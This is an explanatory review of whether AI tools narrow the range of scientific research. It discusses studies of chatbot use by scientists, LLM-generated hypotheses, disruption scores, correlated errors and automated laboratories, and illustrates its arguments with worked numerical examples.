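Scientists mostly use chatbots for work that the study does not measure. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) estimates that about 1.3 million people use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics each week, together sending an average of 8.4 million messages. The 1.3 million includes students and engineers as well as scientists, but it is large compared with the 310,957 papers that the classifier flagged over 45 years.

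Axios reports in *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) that most of the scientists and engineers in OpenAI's data use ChatGPT for writing and communication, and the smallest share use it for analysis and calculations. Abstracts often mention the analysis but seldom mention help with writing.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* avoids this problem by looking for signs of chatbot use in the text itself. Kusumegi and his co-authors had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023. They compared the words in the rewrites with those in the human originals, then searched newer abstracts for word patterns typical of the rewrites. The data cover 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on the servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

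After their first flagged abstract, authors posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN, relative to similar authors without one. The tests with meaningless labels showed that part of this rise comes from using a flagged paper to date adoption.

The differences between groups of authors suggest that any real gain may come from help with writing in English. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3% among authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. Among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the rise ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that language models help most where writing in English takes the most effort. Help with writing could not have produced the higher output of AI adopters in the decades before ChatGPT, because tools such as neural networks that classify scans do not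 help with writing. Similar productivity gaps in the two studies may therefore have different causes.

The papers may also differ in quality. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference by June 2024 among preprints whose abstracts showed no signs of AI writing, and with a lower chance among AI-assisted ones. Many of these preprints were only months old by then, but reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same pattern.

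### What chatbot users read and cite

Kusumegi and colleagues' results on the range of literature that scientists use point in the opposite direction from the *Nature* study's. They had records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, including whether the reader arrived from Google or Bing. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing. Compared with readers arriving from Google, Bing users then opened books at a 26.3% higher rate, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited.

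The team found a similar shift in 101.6 million citations. After adopting language models, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average 0.379 years younger and had 2.34% less citation impact. The lower impact may partly reflect the works' younger age, because newer works have had less time to collect citations.

Kusumegi and colleagues describe this as a more diverse knowledge base, but they measured the average age, popularity and format of the works cited. If every adopter began citing the same new and little-known textbook, all three averages would move in the reported direction while the literature became more concentrated. A better test would count how many different works a fixed number of adopters cite between them. The shift towards newer work is also ambiguous, because a preference for newer articles was part of the narrowing in Evans's 2008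 study of online journals.

The analysis also leaves out references that chatbots invent. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that Mathijs de Vaan, one of the study's authors, and his team evaluated only citations they could confirm were real. They are studying the invented ones separately.

### Ideas from language models

Kusumegi and colleagues studied finished manuscripts, but a chatbot can also suggest what to investigate. Evans and other researchers at the University of Chicago tested such suggestions on working scientists. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the factual background and central puzzle from each preprint, and 26 other models then proposed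 hypotheses without access to the authors' own.

The team sent each of the preprints' authors five clearly different hypotheses about their own paper and asked them to rate how novel, feasible and probable each one was, and how willing they would be to adopt it. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. That is about one scientist for every 18 preprints, but those who replied did not differ measurably from those who didn't.

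Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, which answer directly. Given the same puzzle, they proposed very similar hypotheses. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, proposed more varied ones. The comparison between reasoning models and human scientists was inconclusive, so the study does not show that scientists' hypotheses are more varied than those of the best models it tested. The lack of variety among chat models may therefore be a limitation of one generation of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end before reasoning models appeared.

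One weakness persisted across all the models, including two systems that could search the web. They proposed null hypotheses, such as the idea that a drug has no effect on a disease, less often than humans, who do so occasionally. One version of the abstract overstates this result, saying that no model proposes null hypotheses spontaneously. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from the literature, because scientists tend not to publish failed experiments.

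The ratings also show that scientists may not study a wider range of ideas even if a model offers them one. They preferred ideas that resembled their own, even though they considered those ideas less novel. Each extra point an idea received for probability was associated with a rise of 0.31 in their willingness to adopt it, compared with 0.12 for each extra point for novelty.

The experiment has an important limit as evidence about narrowing, because human authors had already chosen every puzzle and the models only proposed answers. Models that choose the questions themselves might be more or less varied. Tang and Yang's results suggest they would be less varied, at least for the AI research agents tested.

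### Did the literature change after ChatGPT?

Bao and colleagues also looked for signs of these habits in 38,863,847 papers on medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* appears to be another version of the same study, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

The team used SPECTER 2.0, as the *Nature* study did, but measured a field's breadth by the average distance of its papers from the centre rather than the largest distance. In medicine, breadth grew at first after language models arrived, then contracted. The centre of each field also moved away from its 2010 position, farther in medicine than in social science.

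Before ChatGPT, the share of abstracts that reported no null results had been falling, perhaps because of reforms that encouraged scientists to register their plans in advance and publish whatever they found. After November 2022, it rose again in both fields.

Bao and colleagues attribute these changes to language models, but they compared years, not papers written with and without AI. Among other changes in the same period, research on COVID-19 grew enormously from 2020 and then declined, which could by itself move the centre of medicine and alter its breadth. Comparing specialties that adopted chatbots early with those that adopted them late would help separate the two causes, especially if the researchers left out papers on COVID-19.

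Chatbots may also make abstracts sound alike without changing what the research is about. If thousands of authors use the same model to polish their text, SPECTER 2.0 could place their papers closer together. Standard journal statements had a similar effect in Bekkerman and colleagues' analysis of health research.

### Analysing data and choosing questions

According to the *Nature* study, AI narrows research by making questions with plentiful data easier to answer. A chatbot that proposes research questions could influence scientists' choices more directly, even in fields with little data.

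In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined how often scientists let it do so. They analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT under an OpenAI programme for researchers. All three researchers are OpenAI employees or contractors. To protect privacy, an automated tool sorted the messages and nobody read them, so nobody could check the sorting by hand.

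Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use of ChatGPT. But OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a summary of the research, states that 68% of the scientists used it to develop research ideas. Scientists needed to send only three relevant messages over the whole study period to be counted, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西.

| What the scientist did | Share of messages about ideas |
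|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea | 36% |
| Supplied a specific question for ChatGPT to work on | 35% |
| Asked ChatGPT to propose research questions | 23% |
| Could not be classified | 6% |

In about seven of every ten such messages, the scientist brought the question or the idea. But Liao and colleagues found that scientists still exploring possible directions often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. They typically supplied the question themselves only once they were developing something specific. Early choices matter most for the range of topics studied, because later work stays within the chosen direction.

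Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on research integrity, warned that using AI to generate ideas could concentrate research on the same popular topics. Liao said nobody yet knows how many of the suggestions end up in papers. Both comments appear in 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese report based on a *Nature* news story. The OpenAI study cannot show whether ChatGPT narrows the range of research topics, because it does not compare scientists' topics before and after they began using it. Its participants had also signed up for an AI programme, so they are probably keener on the technology than most of their colleagues.

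Some scientists expect AI to broaden their work. When Liao and colleagues asked scientists why AI would speed up discovery, 14% of the reasons they gave were about exploring a wider range of questions and 52% were about finishing tasks faster, according to 智东西.

An invented example shows why the effect of a chatbot's suggestions could be hard to see at first. Suppose a field has 100 possible questions and 100 scientists, who each pick one question at random. On average they will cover 63 of the questions, because some scientists will pick the same one. Now suppose some of the scientists instead take a question from a chatbot, which picks at random from its own shorter list.

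| Scientists who follow the chatbot | Questions covered if its list has 10 | Questions covered if its list has 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 63 |
| 10 of 100 | 62 | 63 |
| 50 of 100 | 46 | 57 |
| All | 10 | 37 |

When a tenth of the scientists follow the chatbot's suggestions, the field loses at most one question. When half do, the loss is much larger and depends heavily on how varied the suggestions are. Measurements from a period when few scientists took ideas from AI would therefore be weak evidence about a period when most do.

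The result also depends on which questions the chatbot suggests. If its ten questions were ones nobody in the field had considered, ten scientists following its suggestions would raise the total from 63 to 66, but 50 would lower it to 49. A chatbot could therefore widen a field when few scientists use it and narrow the field once many do. Real chatbots vary their suggestions with what a scientist tells them, so the crowding should be milder than in this example, and mildest for scientists who bring their own ideas.

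A study of Claude, a different chatbot, suggests that AI may still draw scientists towards problems that suit it. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, and not on the problems they considered hardest. This resembles the search under the lamp post that Hao and colleagues describe, except that scientists are drawn by the model's ability, whether or not there is much data. But a preference for certain tasks need not narrow the range of topics. Two biologists can both use Claude to write code, one for a study of beetles and the other for a study of kidneys.

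Hao and colleagues see potential in the newer systems. According to the University of Chicago, they think models that can generate highly probable text are also well placed to recognise surprising data. For example, a scientist could ask such a model which of her measurements least resembles anything in the literature, and investigate that one first.

### Open problems in mathematics

By late 2026, AI had solved major open problems in mathematics. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-standing problems and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The *Nature* study excludes mathematics, and Hao and colleagues describe the AI in their data as a tool mainly for processing data and recognising patterns. For most of the period from 1980 to 2025, hardly any AI could find mathematical proofs.

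It also weakens the study's main explanation for why AI research clusters. Mathematicians do not need many labelled examples of a conjecture to prove it, so a shortage of data would not stop them from using AI on a question, as it might stop geologists. Their use of AI may depend instead on other things, such as whether a problem has a precise statement and whether a computer can check the answer. If so, AI research could still cluster, but on different topics from those in the study.

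These results do not show that mathematics, let alone science, has become broader. Open problems are questions that mathematicians have already posed, often famous ones that many people have worked on. Solving them fits Hao and colleagues' concern that AI answers known questions more than it raises new ones. A proof can also open up new subjects, but that would only show in what mathematicians work on in later years.

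Success in mathematics also would not carry over directly to the six natural sciences in the study. A computer can check a proof, but someone has to take measurements at a volcano to test a new hypothesis about it.

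## Is a narrower focus bad for science?

Lisa Messeri, a sociocultural anthropologist at Yale University, told Zhao that the study should set off "loud alarm bells", because science is collective and AI seems to help individuals at the expense of science. Dolgin wrote in *AI Boosts Research Careers but Flattens Scientific Discovery*, a report for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, that AI was pushing scientists into the same crowded areas of research. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the study's figures on Marginal Revolution and added that less breadth and less engagement need not be bad.

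The study does not show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it used to. *The uncritical adoption of AI in science is alarming*, a May 2026 comment article in Nature, nevertheless lists the narrow focus of AI papers among problems that are "already apparent". Whether this focus is a problem depends on what scientists gain by working on the same questions and what they miss by not studying others.

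### Local peaks

Hao and colleagues worry that if scientists all work on the same popular topics, science could get stuck on "local maxima". A local maximum is the top of a hill, where every step leads down even if there is a higher peak elsewhere. In science, it would be an explanation that small changes cannot improve, although a very different one would be better.

In their essay *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe two cases in which scientists worked from a wrong theory. Before geologists understood that continents move, they tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and more papers on cooling would not have led them to the right answer. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe kept their predictions accurate by adding epicycles, small circles on top of each planet's main orbit. The model with the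 Sun at the centre did not predict the planets' movements much better, but it explained them far more simply. Because scientists often judge AI models by how well they predict, Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI could keep a wrong theory in use in the same way.

These examples show that a whole field can be wrong for a long time, but not how often that happens or whether AI makes it more likely. A local peak is also easier to recognise once someone has found a higher one. Many fields have kept working on an established idea because it was correct.

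Hao and colleagues concede that crowding has benefits. When many scientists study the same thing, they are more likely to repeat and extend one another's results, and they may reach practical solutions sooner.

### When concentration pays

Researchers who study decisions describe this as a trade-off between exploitation (putting more work into something that already looks promising) and exploration (trying something whose value is still unknown).

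An invented example shows why a field needs both. Suppose it has 40 teams and one familiar question, which each team that works on it has a 10% chance of answering. A team can instead take up a new question of its own, with a 2% chance of success. Every answer is equally valuable, but answering the same question twice adds nothing. If *n* teams choose the familiar question, the expected number of questions answered is:

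(1 − 0.9^*n*) + 0.02 × (40 − *n*)

Now suppose an AI tool doubles each team's chance on the familiar question to 20% but does not help with the new ones.

| Teams on the familiar question | Expected answers without the tool | Expected answers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 1.27 | 1.49 |
| 16 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Without the tool, the best number of teams to have on the familiar question is 16. A seventeenth would add less than two percentage points to the chance of answering it, so that team would do more good elsewhere. But teams can also spread out too much. In this example, having only one team on the familiar question is slightly worse than having all 40 on it.

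The teams may not divide themselves up this way. If all 40 work on the familiar question and are equally likely to get the credit, each has about a 2.5% chance of getting it. That is better than the 2% chance a team would have working alone on a different question, so no team has a reason to switch. This is the public goods problem that Evans described to Riddle.

The tool makes the crowding more wasteful. The field now needs only 11 teams on the familiar question, but each team that stays still has a 2.5% chance of getting the credit. When everyone stays, the tool raises the expected number of answers by only about 0.01. The tool would have raised it by 0.20 if the teams had been divided optimally both before and after its arrival.

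The example leaves out some advantages of concentration. A second answer to the same question can expose a mistake in the first, and a large shared effort can produce something that separate teams could not. AlphaFold, for example, depended on decades of concentrated work on protein structures, and its release made neglected proteins easier to study.

Exploration can also do more harm than good. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes models by Joshua Gans in which highly capable AI encourages exploratory research that leaves wider gaps between the things scientists know. These gaps can slow economic growth even though AI makes each scientist more productive. In these models, modestly capable AI can raise growth when new ideas are getting harder to find.

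A narrower focus is easiest to defend when scientists work on the most promising questions. The *Nature* study gives little evidence that AI users do this, since AI use was almost unrelated to a topic's prior impact.

Tang and Yang's results for AI research agents are less favourable still. They generated 219,655 ideas using five language models and five agent frameworks, the software that directs a model through a research task. The ideas stayed much closer to the papers the agents had started from than later human research did, and they fell in areas where past papers had had less impact. The test shows what the agents propose, not what a laboratory would pursue, since a scientist could discard most of the ideas. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) treats narrowing as evidence about current tools, not future ones. More capable systems might compensate for it by deliberately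 varying their assumptions and methods.

Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks researchers too often start with the tool. "When you have a hammer, you go around looking for nails," he told Riddle. He praised AlphaFold 2 as a breakthrough but was disappointed by AlphaGenome, a newer Google DeepMind system that predicts how DNA sequences affect gene regulation. He said making sense of its predictions took more effort than it was worth. Žiga Avsec of Google DeepMind replied that AlphaGenome could help scientists identify the genetic variants that cause rare diseases and design new treatments. One scientist's experience can't establish how useful AlphaGenome is, but Salzberg's advice to his students to choose an important problem first applies to any tool.

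Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University who studies how science works, told Zhao that forcing scientists away from data-heavy methods would not improve science. Salzberg's advice does not require that, because a biologist who starts with an important disease may well find that a neural network trained on a million images is the best way to study it.

### Many studies with the same mistake

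Having many scientists work on the same problem helps them catch errors only if their studies can go wrong in different ways. If a hundred teams train their models on the same faulty dataset, they may all confirm the same false result.

Statisticians can calculate how much this matters. Suppose each study's estimate has a typical error of *s*, and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of *ρ*. The typical error of the average of *n* studies is then:

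*s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*)

With a typical error of 10 for each study, the results are:

| Number of studies | Error of the average, independent studies | Error of the average, correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 5.0 |

With even this modest correlation, the error never falls below 5, however many studies there are. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* describes the same pattern in AI-assisted research. Higher output cancels out random noise, with diminishing returns, but the errors become correlated and researchers share the same blind spots.

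Messeri had raised this concern in March 2024 in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, a *Nature* paper she wrote with the psychologist M. J. Crockett. They compared science to farming, where planting a single crop is more efficient but lets one disease destroy the whole field. They warned that AI could create a "monoculture of knowing", in which scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, researchers used more questionnaires and observed behaviour less, because questionnaires are easier to run online.

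Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists might not notice the change. Surrounded by new findings, scientists could mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all testable hypotheses, which the two researchers call an "illusion of exploratory breadth". They also describe a "monoculture of knowers", in which scientists treat AI as neutral although it reflects its training data and its developers' outlook. They cite evidence that diverse teams solve problems better and that scientists' race and gender are associated with the topics they choose.

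Their article is an argument about risks, and only part of it applies to the *Nature* study. The monoculture of knowers matters most when researchers use AI to simulate human participants, which is proposed mainly for the social sciences, a field the study excludes. The study also covers different kinds of AI. A support vector machine that sorts rocks and a chatbot that proposes hypotheses have different weaknesses, so papers that use them don't necessarily share errors.

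Shared errors have occurred in individual areas of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19, none of which produced a clinically useful tool because their methods were flawed. The pandemic drew many researchers to this urgent problem, but they did not correct the errors in time to help patients. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that mistakes in using machine learning have affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields.

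*When AI Meets Science* found that journals retract AI-based papers at a higher rate than other papers. This could mean that AI-based papers contain more errors or fraud, or that their greater visibility makes readers more likely to find a problem. The finding does not show that a narrow range of topics causes the retractions.

Someone also has to notice when a result looks wrong. According to the May 2026 comment in Nature, scientists learn much of this skill through routine work early in their careers, when they find out what reasonable data look like and pick up details of a technique that methods sections leave out. If AI does that work, the next generation of scientists may be unable to supervise the AI.

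Science could also become uniform in method without becoming narrower in subject. *Will AI spark a scientific renaissance — or a diffuse monoculture?*, a letter published in Nature in June 2026, gives the example of research on depression, which requires knowledge of symptoms, brain imaging, algorithms and clinical trials. AI can help one researcher work across all four. But once the process is easy to automate, people can run it on one dataset after another and produce many similar papers without asking whether the original question made sense. If those papers covered a hundred diseases, a measure of topical breadth might show no narrowing.

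### More papers, slower progress

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that the number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, as far as anyone can measure it, stayed level or slowed. In one survey they cite, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from the later decades of the twentieth century about as important as those from the earlier decades, although far more people were doing research by then. Another analysis found that the share of prizewinning discoveries less than 20 years old fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. That could mean that major discoveries have become rarer, or that committees take longer to recognise them.

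Evans and Johan Chu had proposed an explanation in their earlier study of 90 million papers, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). They argued that publishing a large number of new papers "entrenches top-cited papers" because scientists who can't keep up with their field rely on papers that are already famous. A new idea then has little chance of attracting enough readers to compete.

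In *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist looks back on more than fifty years in the field and agrees with Chu and Evans's *Slowed canonical progress* that accepted ideas have become harder to challenge. The immunologist says most disciplines now publish about 16 times as many papers a year as they did fifty years ago.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if overproduction of papers is slowing science, AI will slow it further. They compare using AI to publish faster with adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

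The *Nature* study is only partly relevant to this argument. AI papers make up 0.75% of its collection, far too few to have caused a slowdown that began decades ago. The matched comparison suggests that AI adopters publish about 10% more papers, too small an increase to flood the literature. Chatbots could have a larger effect, because far more scientists use them and writing a paper takes time in every field. The finding that best fits Chu and Evans's account is that citations are more unequal among AI papers than among others, although the papers' ages could explain some of that difference.

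The argument is also weaker if AI helps scientists find the good papers among the many published, or makes breakthroughs itself. AI solved major open problems in mathematics in 2026, after Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay. They did acknowledge that AI might not slow every field and could help by finding errors in published research.

In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Requarth (2026) accepts that AI may narrow research but blames the way institutions reward scientists. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, funds about 19% of applications. Scientists therefore need a steady supply of papers to support their next application, and safe projects provide one. In a 2015 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 69% said that projects expected to give quick results had too much influence on the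 direction of research. Requarth thinks AI mostly helps scientists succeed within this system.

Other evidence suggests that the problem is older than the current enthusiasm for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of biomedical research that found scientists concentrated too heavily on molecules already considered important, and that this had worsened over time.

Funders may now be adding a second incentive. Aiken (2026) writes in *Issues in Science and Technology* that they are prioritising AI even as other research funding is under threat. Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between funding and AI use, but they were testing whether funders favoured AI research on some topics more than others. Funders could favour AI equally across all topics and still draw scientists away from other methods.

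Incentives and AI can both be to blame. In the example with 40 teams, competition for credit causes the crowding, and the AI tool makes it more wasteful. If institutions gave more credit for answering neglected questions, the same tool would free 29 of the 40 teams to work on other questions.

### Are AI papers less disruptive?

Hao and colleagues support their case with disruption scores, which measure whether later research cites a paper instead of the work it built on. For each paper, one counts the later papers that cite it but none of its references (*a*), those that cite both it and at least one of its references (*b*), and those that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself (*c*). The score is:

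(*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*)

The disruption score ranges from −1 to 1. A high score is meant to identify research that sends a field in a new direction, and a low score to identify research that develops existing ideas. In a comparison of 23.2 million papers, AI papers scored lower than the rest. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI papers mainly advance established fields.

This is more striking because AI papers come from smaller teams on average. Earlier research by Evans and others found that small teams tend to produce disruptive work while large teams tend to develop existing ideas, so one would expect AI papers to score higher.

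But the score is disputed, and some of the objections could affect this comparison. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) points out that reference lists have grown several times longer over the last half-century. The more references a paper has, the more likely it is that a later paper citing it will also cite one of them. Suppose each later paper has a 3% chance of citing each reference. If the original has ten references, 74% of the papers citing it will cite none of them, and its score will be 0.47, leaving out *c* for simplicity. With 40 references, only 30% will cite none of them, and the score will fall to −0.41, even if the discovery is the same.

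Most AI papers are recent, so they probably have longer reference lists than the average non-AI paper in the study. Hao and colleagues compared papers within each discipline but do not say they compared papers from the same year. Part of the difference in disruption could therefore be due to when the papers were published.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) identifies another problem. If a database has no references for a paper, *b* and *c* are both zero, and the paper gets a perfect score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Missing references are more common in older records. In one large dataset, removing the papers with perfect scores eliminated the apparent decline in disruption. Older papers with missing references would also raise the average for non-AI research. Hao and colleagues may have avoided this problem. They used only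 papers with intact reference records in their main citation analysis, but they don't say whether they did the same for disruption.

The score can also miss an obvious breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it does not count the AlphaFold paper as disruptive. This is presumably because biologists who cite AlphaFold also cite earlier research on protein structures, even if they now work very differently.

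Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *More papers, fewer breakthroughs*, reached a different result using Scopus, a commercial database. At first, AI papers were about as disruptive as the average paper or slightly less so, but more recently they have begun to score above it. AI was most strongly associated with disruption in fields with well-organised data, such as the life sciences, while progress in the health sciences was more incremental. Because Chen and colleagues followed the scores over time, differences in publication dates are less of a problem than they would be in a single average for 1980 to 2025. They caution that their findings are associations, which citation habits or changes in team size could explain.

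AI also looks better on measures of novelty. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* reports that papers using AI tend to score higher on two such measures, including one for new combinations of existing knowledge, though the result depends on how researchers use AI. Papers can be novel in this sense and still cover a narrow range of topics, since a hundred papers on lung scans could each combine ideas in a new way.

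*What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023) reviews the research on the score and finds that some modified versions agree better with other evidence than the original does. Leibel and Bornmann think researchers need to understand the score better before anyone uses it to evaluate science. Until someone repeats the AI comparison with papers of the same age and similar reference lists, the comparison is weak evidence that AI makes research less original.

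### Do broader subfields do better?

Hao and colleagues also tested directly whether breadth helps. They divided their papers into 252 subfields and measured each subfield's knowledge extent, average citations and average disruption score in each era of AI. If breadth is good for science, one might expect broader subfields to have more influential or more original papers.

A subfield's breadth had almost no relationship with its citations or disruption. Almost all the correlations were below 0.1 in size, so in those cases breadth accounted for less than 1% of the differences between subfields. With 252 subfields, a correlation would have to be about 0.12 before researchers would usually rule out chance.

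Hao and colleagues infer that variety does not hinder a subfield and probably benefits science by giving researchers more to choose from. The correlations are consistent with the first claim but do not support the second. A critic could use the same numbers to argue that a narrow focus does not hinder a subfield either.

The numbers don't show that narrowing is harmless either. Correlations can miss a curved relationship, and the example with 40 teams suggests one, with both too much and too little concentration being harmful. Suppose five subfields have breadths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and performance scores of 1, 3, 4, 3 and 1. The correlation is exactly zero, although breadth matters a great deal and the middle subfield does best.

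Subfields differ in ways unrelated to breadth, such as how many papers their scientists usually cite. Comparing subfields at one point in time also cannot show what happens when one of them narrows.

A deeper problem with using citations to test Hao and colleagues' worry is that scientists crowded onto a local peak would still cite one another, perhaps more than before, because so many would be working on the same thing. Geologists who explained mountains by the cooling of the Earth could have had excellent citation counts. A field can look successful by this measure as long as its members agree on what is worth citing.

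A better test would follow subfields over time and judge them by something other than citations. Economists have measured progress in general this way, using crop yields for agriculture and life expectancy for medicine. Researchers could find subfields that became narrower after adopting AI, match them with similar ones that did not, and count how many new treatments or independently confirmed results each produced over the next ten or twenty years. Much of that period has already passed for machine learning and image recognition, but it has barely begun for chatbots.

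## What could make AI widen the range of research?

"I don't think this is how AI has to shape science," Evans told Zhao. He, his co-authors and several other researchers have suggested ways to bring AI to neglected subjects. These suggestions could be worth trying even if science as a whole has not narrowed. But several are based on the assumption that AI research clusters where data are plentiful, and the evidence for that is limited.

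### Building datasets where there are few

Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, wants larger and better datasets in fields that have made little use of AI. If scientists use AI wherever data are available, a large dataset of soil fungi measurements should lead them to use AI in that field too.

The best precedent is the Protein Data Bank, the archive that made AlphaFold possible. AlphaFold's predictions then drew biologists towards less-studied proteins. But the archive took decades and billions of dollars to build, and funders can't predict which other data collections will be as useful.

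Making existing data easier to use would be a cheaper start. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a policy essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, suggests that AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, could extract data from PDFs and old download portals. The essay also calls for new open datasets and asks whether agents could help choose them. Some of its authors have already worked with human experts to try to identify the most important datasets for fusion energy. An agent that learned from the existing literature, however, might recommend subjects already well covered.

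A new dataset can also draw researchers to a different topic without widening the range of research. If hundreds of teams left protein structures for soil fungi, research would be just as concentrated as before. And for some of the questions that worry Hao and colleagues most, no amount of funding would produce enough data. The origin of life is one example because, as far as anyone knows, life on Earth began only once.

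### AI that makes new observations

Hao and colleagues propose AI with "sensory and experimental capacity", which would help scientists gather new kinds of data instead of analysing what they already have. They cite a 2009 paper on automating science and a 2020 paper on a mobile robotic chemist as precedents. They argue that new ways of observing nature have most consistently led to major discoveries.

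That history is a reason to build new instruments, but it doesn't show that AI would use them to study anything new. For example, a robot told to improve a known catalyst will produce a lot of data about that catalyst.

The authors' project page, the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, suggests an answer, which is to use predictive models to find what they fail to predict. In information theory, the surprise of an observation depends on the probability *p* that a model gave it beforehand:

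Surprise = −ln(*p*)

A reading the model gave a 50% chance scores 0.7, and one it gave a 0.1% chance scores 6.9. An automated telescope or seismometer could spend its next hour on whatever scored highest. But a broken sensor also produces improbable readings, so someone has to repeat the measurement to find out which surprises are real.

### More ideas than experiments

Laboratory time is already short, according to *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The study combined a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of more than 600 scientists.

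About three-quarters of the scientists said AI saved them time, an average of 6.9 hours a week, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. They put nearly 30% of the time saved into producing more research and about 20%, or 1.4 hours, into experiments and data collection. In many disciplines, researchers already spent nearly eight hours a week on experiments and data collection, so the extra time would add roughly a sixth.

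Checking AI's work uses up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it verifying what AI produces. Someone in that group who saves 6.9 hours would spend at least 1.7 of them checking.

About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. When asked what held them back most, 24% named physical experiments and data collection, the most common answer.

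These figures are self-reported, and several of the researchers work for a company that sells AI. Hall notes that the team recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A backlog of untested hypotheses would be no great loss if the ideas were poor, and the team did not assess their quality, as Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. He suspects, though, that many are worth considering.

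The shortage of experiments is an argument for the authors' proposal, since AI that only suggests ideas would add to the number waiting to be tested. It is also an obstacle, because scientists who can't test everything may choose what is quick to test. More than 60% of those surveyed said AI had broadened their outlook and led them to more ambitious subjects. Yet nearly half said it pushed them towards safer projects, with plentiful data and clear standards of success, and fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to take on risky, unfamiliar ones.

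A hypothetical laboratory shows how both answers can be true. It needs one week to test a familiar idea and five weeks to test an unfamiliar one. Every idea is equally likely to work, and every success earns the same credit, so the laboratory starts with the ideas that are quickest to test.

| | Ideas available | Weeks of laboratory time | Familiar ideas tested | Unfamiliar ideas tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
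| Before AI | 4 familiar, 2 unfamiliar | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| With AI | 20 familiar, 10 unfamiliar | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| With AI and twice the laboratory time | 20 familiar, 10 unfamiliar | 28 | 20 | 1 |

AI gives this laboratory five times as many unfamiliar ideas, but the laboratory stops testing them. Doubling its capacity adds 14 weeks. Familiar ideas still in the queue take six of those weeks, and the remaining eight are enough to test only one unfamiliar idea.

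### Programmes for automated laboratories

Governments and companies have begun paying for more experimental capacity. Google DeepMind and DeepTech describe several of the programmes.

| Programme | Backer | What it provides | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of automated laboratories | US National Science Foundation | Facilities spread across the country | $100 million |
| DREAM Cloud Lab, Northwestern University | US National Science Foundation | Proteins that AI designs and machines make and test | $20 million |
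| Genesis Mission | US Department of Energy | Links between national laboratories, universities and AI companies | Nearly 300 projects |
| Laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute, London | Google DeepMind | A company laboratory inside a biomedical institute | Not stated |

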